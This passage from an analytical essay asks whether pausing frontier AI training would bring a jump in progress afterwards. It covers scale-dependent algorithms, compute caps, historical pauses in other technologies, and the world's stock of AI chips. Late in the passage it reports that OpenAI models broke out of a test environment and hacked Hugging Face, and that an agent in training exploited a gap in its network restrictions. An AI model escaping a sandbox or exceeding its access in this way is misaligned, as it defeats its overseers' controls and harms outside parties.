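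The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 scale is more than a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. A small error in either exponent could change the result greatly. Few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The effect's direction is more certain than its size, because the gap widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

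### What sudden compute does for an old method

These results help show how much weaker a model as large as GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it in 2018, a question Stein-Perlman raised in a 2023 AI Impacts post on overhang. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a developer working at the typical 2023 scale would have wasted about 90% of the compute with an early Transformer and more than 99.9% with an LSTM. GPT-4 was far larger than the typical 2023 model, so the outdated budget rule would have wasted more of its developers' compute. The comparison also leaves out the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and the engineering needed to run thousands of chips together.

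A sudden supply of compute is therefore much more useful if a method that can use it well already exists. In 2012 Krizhevsky had convolutional networks, which were more than twenty years old. If the same graphics cards had gone to researchers whose methods gained little from scale, the results might have been as poor as Grasp's on the 2019 machine.

If a pause caps the size of training runs, researchers may overlook scale-dependent methods because they look unimpressive in small tests, which slows progress. But if researchers do find such a method, it becomes more valuable as soon as the cap ends. Their first large model could then improve by more than the extra compute alone would suggest.

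The strength of these effects from one year to the next is uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that they are probably small over short periods. In an example with invented numbers, a company triples its training compute in a year. Its new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3 at the new scale, and would have reduced it by a factor of 2.5 at the old one. Most of the gain would therefore remain if compute stopped growing.

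This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results, which cover a decade of rapidly growing compute. They estimate that the Transformer's advantage was already about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, so much of the benefit was available immediately. But Davidson's conclusion depends on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress, and he asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

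### Inventing new methods under a cap

A cap on compute could also slow the search for new methods, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how much compute they need. He listed 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the operations in all the training experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

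Many innovations needed little computing power. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations and ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of these needed thousands of chips for a short time.

Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't either. Researchers under a cap would look for experiments that needed less compute, so the share of innovations within reach might be higher than half.

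Barnett found that the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, leaving out innovations that needed almost none. All eight innovations that Barnett dates to 2024 used more than the roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations it took to train GPT-2. A cap at that level would have blocked all eight, though it would have allowed half of the whole list. The newer papers may have used more compute only because it was available. If the trend continues, however, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10²⁴ operations, and a cap at that higher level could slow progress.

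Counting innovations also treats them as equally important. Of the two that matter most in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the Transformer used about a fiftieth of the compute permitted under the GPT-2 cap, while the Chinchilla experiments used about fifty times the limit. A strict cap might therefore have allowed the Transformer, the larger advance, but prevented the Chinchilla experiments, at least in the form they took.

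Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests that showed an innovation still worked in large models, both of which could be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that large tests matter most for scale-dependent methods, because small tests understate their value.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives compute a larger role. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year, and that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power to test their extra ideas. Allowing for this reduces AI's share to below half. He uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

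rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If this is right, cutting research compute to a tenth while keeping the same staff would reduce the rate of progress to about 35%. The exponents are assumptions. Tadepalli argues that his main conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation, but the 35% figure does. He concludes that the result favors rules restricting research compute, which seems to contradict Barnett, but they partly answer different questions. A limit on each experiment would still allow many inventions, while a limit on a company's total research compute would reduce how many ideas it could try. Barnett also considered caps on total use, but he compared them with the compute used for one successful paper, not a whole research program.

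### The algorithmic share of recent progress

Better methods probably account for about half or more of recent progress in language models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in compute.

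The capability of leading models grew by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, a little over half of the total. These methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold a year.

The annual fall could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold, because the three Llama generations gave quite different values of k. Ho and colleagues also assumed that a new method helps equally at every scale, since they had too little data to test this. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the half credited to methods would have been smaller without growing compute.

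Progress has probably sped up since then, and a change of method seems to be an important reason. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress almost doubled from April 2024, although their test often gave false alarms on simulated data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models use more compute for each answer, so here too a better method made extra hardware more useful.

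The most direct evidence from a leading developer came in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 budget rule, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so these Claude models used less than about five times as much computing power. If methods improved sixfold a year, they would have contributed a factor of about 500 over three and a half years.

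The disclosure doesn't cover every model. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic distilled some of the smaller ones from larger ones, their training compute would also understate the compute needed to produce them. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left such models out of their estimate.

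Progress may need a lot of hardware even when the final training run is modest. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic may have used far more compute on experiments than on the runs that produced its models. If so, much of the progress credited to algorithms also depended on a large supply of chips.

The effect of a pause therefore depends on whether its compute cap covers experiments. Suppose a law limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations for three years, and methods keep improving sixfold a year. The last model trained under the cap would be about as capable as one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the original methods. If the law also cut research compute to a tenth, three years of improvement would shrink to about one by Greenblatt's equation, and the equivalent would be only about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The sixfold rate comes from a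 period of rapidly growing compute, so even a cap that spared experiments would probably allow less than the larger figure. But a good deal of progress could still take place during such a pause.

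## What happened to other technologies after a pause

If spare hardware would make AI progress jump after a pause, some other technologies should have jumped after a war or a law stopped them while the things they depended on kept improving. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, which Jeffrey Heninger wrote for AI Impacts in December 2023, looks for such cases and concludes that there are no good ones. The closest was the land speed record, which partly caught up after a long stall. But very few of the technologies he examined could have shown the pattern, so the search is only weak evidence about AI.

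### The search

Heninger got several hundred graphs from two collections of historical data. AI Impacts' own set has 21 case studies, most of which track the best performance achieved to date. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a product's average cost and the quantity produced over time.

He looked for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth that brought the technology back to its old trend. When he found this pattern, he investigated the cause. He counted a case only if something outside the technology, such as war or regulation, had stopped progress and a better input had then driven the recovery. An input here means something a technology depends on heavily, as AI depends on chips, vehicles on engines and large structures on steel. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

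The outside cause matters because technologies often stall without one. In AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), Heninger found 18 plateaus in 11 data series, lasting 21 years on average. For example, engineers may get all they can out of one design and then make little progress until somebody invents another.

### Land speed records

Drivers raised the land speed record from 134 mph in 1922 to 368 mph in August 1939, just before the war. John Cobb reached 394 mph in 1947, but nobody went faster until 1963, when Craig Breedlove drove a jet-powered car at 407 mph. Over the next two years Breedlove and his rivals took the record to 601 mph. The table compares the record with a straight line through the speeds of 1922 and 1939.

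| Date | Record (mph) | Prewar trend (mph, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | 368 | 368 |
| September 1947 | 394 | 480 |
| July 1963 | 394 | 690 |
| November 1965 | 601 | 720 |
| October 1970 | 622 | 790 |
| October 1997 | 763 | 1,160 |

The land speed record was rising by only 1.8 mph a year before the second jet car appeared in 1964, and then rose by 164 mph a year through 1965, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*. In little more than two years, jet cars made up nearly 60% of the record's shortfall from its earlier trend, but the record then fell behind again.

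Heninger thinks the cause fits the overhang explanation. The war diverted industry to more urgent work, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service.

The war explains only part of the stall. Cobb set the 1947 record in the car he had driven before the war, and another sixteen years passed before anyone beat it. Breedlove's engine came from an F-86 fighter, so the supply of old military engines probably mattered more than the airliner business. Since 1924 a record car had needed an engine that drove its wheels, and the governing bodies of car and motorcycle racing did not agree to recognize jet cars fully until December 1964. This rule may also have discouraged jet cars, but it cannot have been the main obstacle, because drivers were building them before then.

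Heninger also points out that few people put much money into the land speed record. Even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier, preventing the long stall. This caution is reasonable for the land speed record but less reassuring for AI, because an enforced ban would stop companies from using better hardware early, however much they wanted to. Once the ban ended, they would have a strong reason to use it quickly.

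### Optical fibre and particle accelerators

The graph for optical fibre, the glass cable that carries data as light, best matched the shape Heninger was looking for. The fibre's performance, measured as data rate multiplied by distance, stopped improving in 1985 for about five years, then rose rapidly to its old trend and continued along it. But the pause came from within the industry. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement.

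Particle accelerators, which physicists use to collide particles at high energy, also improved in bursts. Between about 1930 and 2010, their record energy followed three S-shaped curves. Each new type of machine improved slowly, then quickly, then slowed again as it approached its limits, and fast growth resumed with new designs.

Heninger excludes both technologies because a legal pause would not work this way. They are closer to the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described, in which people lack an idea. Fibre shows that a technology can recover several years of lost progress once it gets the pieces it lacked, but not that spare inputs had accumulated in the meantime. The land speed record may have jumped for the same reason as accelerator energy, since the jet engine was an input to the car but also a new type of engine that replaced an old one.

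### Alcohol and nuclear power

Prohibition banned alcoholic drinks in the United States from 1920 to 1933. American manufacturing improved greatly in those years and foreign producers kept making alcohol, so American companies might have been able to sell drinks much more cheaply after the ban. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after Prohibition and looked at consumption instead. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that costs fell sharply.

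This is a poor test because Prohibition ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend, and because drinking also depends on taxes and habits. Even good price data might not have revealed an effect, because alcohol becomes cheaper so slowly. By Heninger's figures, the price of alcohol for drinking at home rose 44% between 2000 and 2023, while prices in general rose 79%, so alcohol became about 1% cheaper each year after inflation. At that rate, the thirteen years of progress missed during Prohibition would have lowered the price by only about 12%.

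Heninger's nuclear example concerns what people expect to happen if restrictions are lifted, since nobody has lifted them. In the 1960s American reactors were becoming steadily cheaper to build, until safety regulation tightened and costs rose dramatically. Supporters of nuclear power argue that more reasonable rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. Heninger argues that if they believed in overhang, they would expect costs to fall to where the old trend would have taken them by now, making reactors a million times cheaper than they are today.

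He concedes that nobody should extend the trend that far. He fitted it to data from 1963 to 1966, and extending it to 2023 accounts for roughly a factor of 100,000 in the millionfold fall. The absurd figure is a reason to distrust the trend line and doesn't show how an industry behaves after a restriction ends. One reader replied that nuclear power does have an overhang of reactor designs that companies have developed but hardly used. The reader expected that if the rules were relaxed, growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and would then speed up.

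### Why pauses might not end in a jump

Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of examples, but calls them speculative. One is that governments seldom lift restrictions completely. The people who won a temporary ban will still be there when it is due to end, and the industry that opposed it will probably have less money and influence. When a ban does end, other rules often replace it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A year later, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines, which still prohibited some experiments. The guidelines have since become looser, but the rules are still stricter than before 1974.

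Heninger goes further and expects most new regulation to be permanent, but one of the studies he cites only partly supports this. It found that about 40% of the policies voters had narrowly approved in state referendums were still in force a century later, while the rest had ended, usually within a few decades. If he is right that governments rarely lift bans fully, history will contain few examples of what happens when they do, so the lack of jumps doesn't show what would happen after a pause that ends on a fixed date.

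Another explanation is that money and people leave. New technologies often depend on investors' hopes of future profit, and even a temporary ban gives investors reason to fear that those profits may never come. Money can return quickly once the ban ends, but by then students will have chosen other subjects and experienced staff found other careers. The shortage of trained people would slow progress even after a complete repeal.

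The remaining explanation concerns who buys the input. Builders of record-breaking cars bought a negligible share of the world's jet engines, so engine makers did not need their business. AI companies, however, are among the main customers for graphics processors and the only market for Google's specialized AI chips. A pause would therefore reduce the money available for better chips, leaving less spare computing power when it ended. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* likewise predicts that a pause would reduce hardware production and research, and the number of people entering the field.

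A reader on the AI Impacts blog suggested that AI might still differ from many other technologies, where progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself. Stopping that research leaves nothing to catch up with. AI's main constraint might instead be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper even if AI development pauses.

The reader and Heninger disagree about how far chips would improve without a growing AI industry. The answer depends on what a pause forbids, since companies that could still sell the use of existing models would still need chips. The reader's point also limits what the historical cases can show, because a technology that never depended heavily on one steadily improving input is weak evidence about one that does. The land speed record did depend on such an input, and of the cases, it comes closest to catching up.

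### Warships after the naval treaties

Another reader suggested warship construction after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. In the Washington Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and they largely stopped building battleships for years. The treaty expired at the end of 1936. By then, aircraft had improved so much that carriers were far more useful. During the Second World War, the United States built ten battleships and 141 carriers, most of them small escort carriers. Counting each escort carrier as three-tenths of a full-sized one, the reader calculated that the new carriers amounted to more than eight times the prewar carrier fleet.

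Heninger had not considered this case, so he looked for data. He found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show an overhang in the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in any other great power's navy. American tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. After talking to the writer of the naval history blog Naval Gazing, Heninger decided not to trust the figures. They did not separate warships from supply and support ships, or ships in service from ships in reserve. They also had the wrong years for the last battleship's retirement and the first nuclear submarine, and in places seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. He concluded that no available dataset for the period was accurate even to within a factor of two.

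He may have used the dataset that Crisher and Souva describe in *Power at Sea*, which covers the same years. They say they counted only active warships. For 1906 to 1946, they included all carriers and submarines, but other ships only above a minimum size and armament. If this was Heninger's source, his first two complaints contradict its stated rules, although the compilers could have applied them badly. The dataset also counts carriers and battleships separately, so it tests the reader's argument more directly than total tonnage does. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends the data to 2025 and adds 20 variables.

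Better data would not remove Heninger's other objection, that a navy's size depends mostly on government spending, which in turn depends on the threat of war. British spending supports him. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of an official history of British war production, estimates each service's annual spending on equipment and stores. Between the financial years ending in March 1934 and March 1939, the Navy's spending rose about fourfold, from £20.9 million to £82.9 million. The Army's rose almost tenfold and the Royal Air Force's almost twelvefold, though the naval treaties had restricted neither. Fear of Germany explains all three increases much better than the end of the treaty does.

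The restriction also did not end all at once. In August 1934, more than two years before the treaty expired, The Spectator's *Bankrupts and Battleships* reported that Germany, France and Italy already had six modern battleships built or under construction. The American increase came later, when the United States was at war. The blogger argued that any war with Japan would have led to many new carriers, with or without the earlier treaties.

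British rearmament provides some evidence about how fast an industry recovers from a lull. Until 1932 British governments assumed in their planning that there would be no major war for ten years, and according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, this left large gaps in military capacity. In 1936 the Air Force began a three-year programme to acquire 8,000 aircraft. Two years later it had received 4,500, of which about 3,000 came from earlier orders and were not the most advanced types. Tight budgets caused some of the delay, but by 1938 the factories could not have handled many more orders. This fits Heninger's argument that lost capacity takes time to rebuild.

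### How many cases could have shown a jump

A graph can test the overhang argument only if it contains a pause that had an outside cause and later ended. Heninger does not say how many of the several hundred graphs contain one. He reports that many pauses led to similar or slower growth, but not how many of those had outside causes.

By a rough count, four of the 18 plateaus on his earlier list began between 1939 and 1945, when the war might have caused them. They were in the fuel efficiency of tractors, the efficiency of steam power plants, the land speed record and the intensity of artificial light. Tractor efficiency had not started improving again when the data ended in 1970, which leaves three plateaus that ended. The record for light intensity rose about ten-billionfold in the 16 years after 1960, but this was because of a new invention, the laser. Only the land speed record clearly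 comes close to Heninger's pattern.

One catch-up in three cases is compatible with almost any view of how often catch-up follows a pause. The chance of finding exactly one among three would be 24% if 10% of such pauses ended in catch-up, and 19% if 70% did. The list covers only part of Heninger's data, and the full collection may contain more usable cases, but he would need many more to tell these rates apart.

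He may also have missed some near matches, such as the altitude record for human flight. It stood from 1935 to 1951, while German engineers developed the V-2 rocket, and by the end of 1968 astronauts had flown around the Moon. This example is also imperfect, since the stall began before the war and governments later spent enormous sums on space flight. But like the land speed record, it combines a long stall, a much better engine developed for military use, and very rapid progress afterwards.

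For its case studies, AI Impacts chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. If jumps often followed pauses, Heninger should have had a good chance of seeing that pattern there, but he found that accelerating growth came before a jump more often than a pause did. This is modest evidence for his view. But AI Impacts didn't choose technologies because a war or a ban had interrupted them, so the collection probably contains few interruptions of that kind.

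Heninger concludes that overhang is plausible but should not be the default expectation, and that AI development would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause. The history supports the first conclusion, because other technologies show no established pattern of jumps after a pause, but it is too limited to support the second. A stronger test would start with a list of wars, bans and treaties that stopped a technology, and record what followed each one, whether or not there was a jump. One reader suggested finding more cases by studying inputs that suddenly became cheap when an important patent expired.

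## How much computing power could be redirected now

At the end of 2025, the AI chips in working data centres were equivalent to between 12 and 16 million Nvidia H100s, and the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of this. Very little of the rest could have been switched within weeks to training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), because most of the chips were under contract, busy serving customers or too loosely connected. But a large training run needs less than 1% of the stock, so freeing a small share of the chips could matter if they were in one place.

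### The stock and its users

Epoch AI bases its world total on chip sales, converted into H100-equivalents by peak speed. The total reached about 20 million by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. But buyers need time to install the chips. If installation takes one quarter, only the roughly 16 million sold by the end of September were running at the end of December. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running. So 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running, at least as many as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used together.

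Individual developers' shares are harder to estimate, because few companies publish them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | A rival's estimate of its power capacity, reported cloud bills, one large site |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Two data centres in Memphis |
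| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | A guess at its share of Google's chips |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | About 1 million | A guess at its share of Meta's chips |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company disclosed its data centre capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into numbers of chips using the power that each generation of Nvidia servers draws and an assumed mix of generations. It also assumed that OpenAI had counted only the power for computing equipment. If OpenAI also counted power for cooling and the rest of the building, the true number of chips would be up to 30% lower.

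OpenAI's spending provides a check. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its computing power grew steadily from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the year, it paid about $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, the same rental price DeepSeek assumed when estimating the cost of its V3 model.

The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, over 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Amazon chips, which are cheaper but need more power for the same work. The estimates for Google and Meta are weaker still. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's models. Meta also needs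 many chips to choose the posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the working stock of computing power, and that the laboratories at Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. The rest probably runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, and AI for images, sound, biology and robotics.

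The share of the world's computing power that leading AI companies could take from others is likely to shrink. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading companies that together start with 20% of the total and keep outgrowing the world's stock at this rate have about 80% after five years, which would leave about 20% with everyone else.

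### How much a large run needs

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training programs might achieve 30% of that. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. A working stock of 16 million could in principle perform 160 times as many operations in that time.

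Nobody could run all those chips as one machine. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and even the largest sites hold only a few percent of the total. Anthropic's main campus, built by Amazon in Indiana, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 3% of the working stock. China's underused data centres had the same problem, because many were small and remote.

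A developer also needs time to prepare. CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, though the company had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Engineers then have to adapt their software, because Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips need different programs. They also have good reason to increase the size of a run in stages, since a method that works well on 10,000 chips may waste most of 100,000.

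### Contracts and customers

Most suitable chips already have a user. In an October interview reported in 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company had sold all its capacity for 2026, nearly all for 2027 and much of it for 2028. Amazon always keeps some capacity for customers who rent on demand, but most of its server agreements last five years. Jassy was defending $220 billion of spending in one year, so he had an interest in describing demand as strong, but long contracts are common across the industry.

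Computing power that is already in use can still move to a new user who pays enough. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved roughly 2% of the working stock from one frontier developer to another, so it did not increase the amount available for frontier AI. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents chips to Anthropic and Google on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to Parekh. Those chips could therefore change hands much faster than chips on a five-year lease.

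A developer can also redirect chips that serve its own customers. This is the quickest source because the developer already controls the chips, but it means giving up revenue or making products slower. Much of this hardware may also be in the wrong place for one large run.

### Lead times for new capacity

When existing chips are not enough, a developer has to wait for new ones. Another Epoch AI study estimates how long the wait is at different levels of investment.

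| What the developer needs | Investment | Typical lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | One to two years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | Two to three years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About two years |
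| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | Four to five years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time a project takes, though individual projects vary widely. xAI built the first part of Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Meta expected to need four or five years for its Hyperion site.

Epoch AI predicted from this that growth in computing power would soon slow. By May 2026 it had not slowed at the leading developers, and Epoch AI then expected another year of roughly fourfold growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. In its earlier study, Epoch AI also said that developers could put off the slowdown in training by giving it a larger share of their chips, which would let training runs keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two. It estimated that OpenAI's stock of computing power was then growing about 2.2-fold a year, so training's share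 would have to more than double each year.

The different lead times also affect what would pile up if demand suddenly stopped. Jassy said that Amazon commits money to buildings about two years ahead but orders servers and network equipment only a few months ahead, and would not order them if it had no use for them. During a long pause, a company in Amazon's position could therefore cut its chip purchases quickly, but would still receive the buildings and power connections it had already ordered.

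### Chips waiting for electricity

In October 2026 Business Insider reported, citing internal Amazon documents, that the company was storing racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips because some data centres had room for them but not enough electricity. According to 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of these racks in August and about $3 billion worth a month afterwards, and had begun to take ownership of them before the data centres were ready so that no competitor could get them first.

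These sums are for deliveries, and the amount in storage at any time may be much smaller. At $3 billion a month, a year's deliveries would equal about a sixth of Amazon's capital spending for 2026. An Amazon spokesman told Business Insider that it was normal to keep finished hardware near its destination, and denied that the company lacked a workable plan for installing it (SecurityDog, 2026, *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*). Epoch AI estimates that installation takes one or two quarters. This implies that millions of chips are always on their way into service, which supports part of Amazon's defence.

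But there was a real shortage of power. Amazon had 13.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in operation and another 44 in development in the United States. Plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that Amazon was paying for housing for them for two or three years. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs Amazon's infrastructure, had promised Jassy in 2023 that capacity would no longer be tight by 2027, but now expected demand to exceed supply that year too.

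The stored racks did not make computing power cheaper, because only working chips can be rented. In mid-October, renting a B200, another recent Nvidia chip, cost $6.01 an hour according to one index, 40% above its January low. The chips in storage are a small overhang, since they need only electricity to run. This overhang could shrink or grow during a pause on training, depending on whether new power supply or new chips arrived faster.

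### Falling rents in November

A month later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", using "overhang" in its commercial sense of unsold stock. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

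SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15 or more per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. SpaceX then offered them to others for early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour, 23% below the market rate. Those H200s are equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the world's working stock at the end of 2025.

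SemiAnalysis attributed the fall mainly to new supply. For most of 2026, large companies had taken nearly all new chips on five-year contracts, and so few shorter leases were signed that their prices were a poor guide to the market. Then several sources of supply arrived together. Nvidia and its partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts into service, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX was building three gigawatts. New US export rules also meant that about 300 megawatts previously rented by foreign customers needed new tenants. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, 300 megawatts would run roughly 270,000 H100-equivalents, and newer chips would provide more.

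By December a customer could reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027. That is about 50,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about eleven weeks if they were all in one well-connected cluster. A company without its own hardware could hope to finish such a run four or five months after placing its order. The 20,000 figure is probably the best indication of how much computing power a newcomer could get at short notice without displacing anyone.

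The fall in rents was too small and recent to prove a general glut. Parekh reports that one index of actual rental deals had fallen 24% for the B300 since mid-October but only about 9% for the B200 since early November. A 9% fall from $6.01 would leave the B200's rent more than a quarter above its January low, although that comparison combines two indexes.

### Shortage beside surplus

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded that there were now two markets. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports his claim that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters. SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk gains if customers believe this. But the claim fits training's need for tightly connected chips, and SpaceX's behaviour supports it. The company was trying to rent outside chips to answer questions from users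 of Grok, its AI model, so that it could use all its unleased Colossus 2 capacity for training.

A chip-hour in one place often cannot replace a chip-hour in another. A developer planning a large run next month needs thousands of recent chips that have power and fast connections and that nobody else is renting. Racks in an Amazon warehouse, a small cluster of H200s and a data centre that opens in 2028 all count towards the world's stock, but none would help that developer. Rents for small clusters can therefore fall while large developers are still short of chips.

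SpaceX's plan shows how a surplus of small clusters could still increase training. Copies of a finished model can run on scattered hardware, so a developer can serve its customers from small clusters and use its best-connected chips to train a new model. Not all spare hardware is suitable, since Musk wanted only GB300s that were already switched on, from suppliers with good software support and physical security. But counting only idle training clusters will underestimate how much computing power a determined developer could assemble for training.

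### What OpenAI's machines did during its pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, which offers a small test of what happens to the hardware. The first pause came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

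OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after its two-week training pause, but continued smaller training runs and tests. Other research and product work also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Many jobs involving Astra, its most capable forthcoming model, had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

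The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the halt to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. OpenAI announced the wider halt on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Some of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days because OpenAI extended the halt in stages.

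ChatGPT and OpenAI's API kept working throughout the pause in frontier model training, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI must also have used some of the paused hardware to attack the new defences, since it made such tests a condition of restarting. The company did not say how many chips were idle or reassigned. Most of its hardware was probably in use, but the large training clusters may not have been.

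Neither pause could have stored up much. An unused hour on a chip is lost, so a reserve can come only from additional or better chips that arrive during a pause. The fastest recent estimate of growth is Epoch AI's figure for the capacity to run AI agents, which rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, 11 days add

4.6^(11/365) − 1 ≈ 0.047

or about 5%. OpenAI would have received these chips anyway. If it had planned to start a 39-day run on the day the pause began, it would have needed about 40% more chips to finish on the original date. It also decided not to restart the run it had stopped in September, so the computing already spent on that run produced no finished model.

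New safety measures used more capacity than the pause could have added. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Even with 4.6-fold annual growth, a company needs about six weeks to increase its capacity by 20%.

### One year and three years

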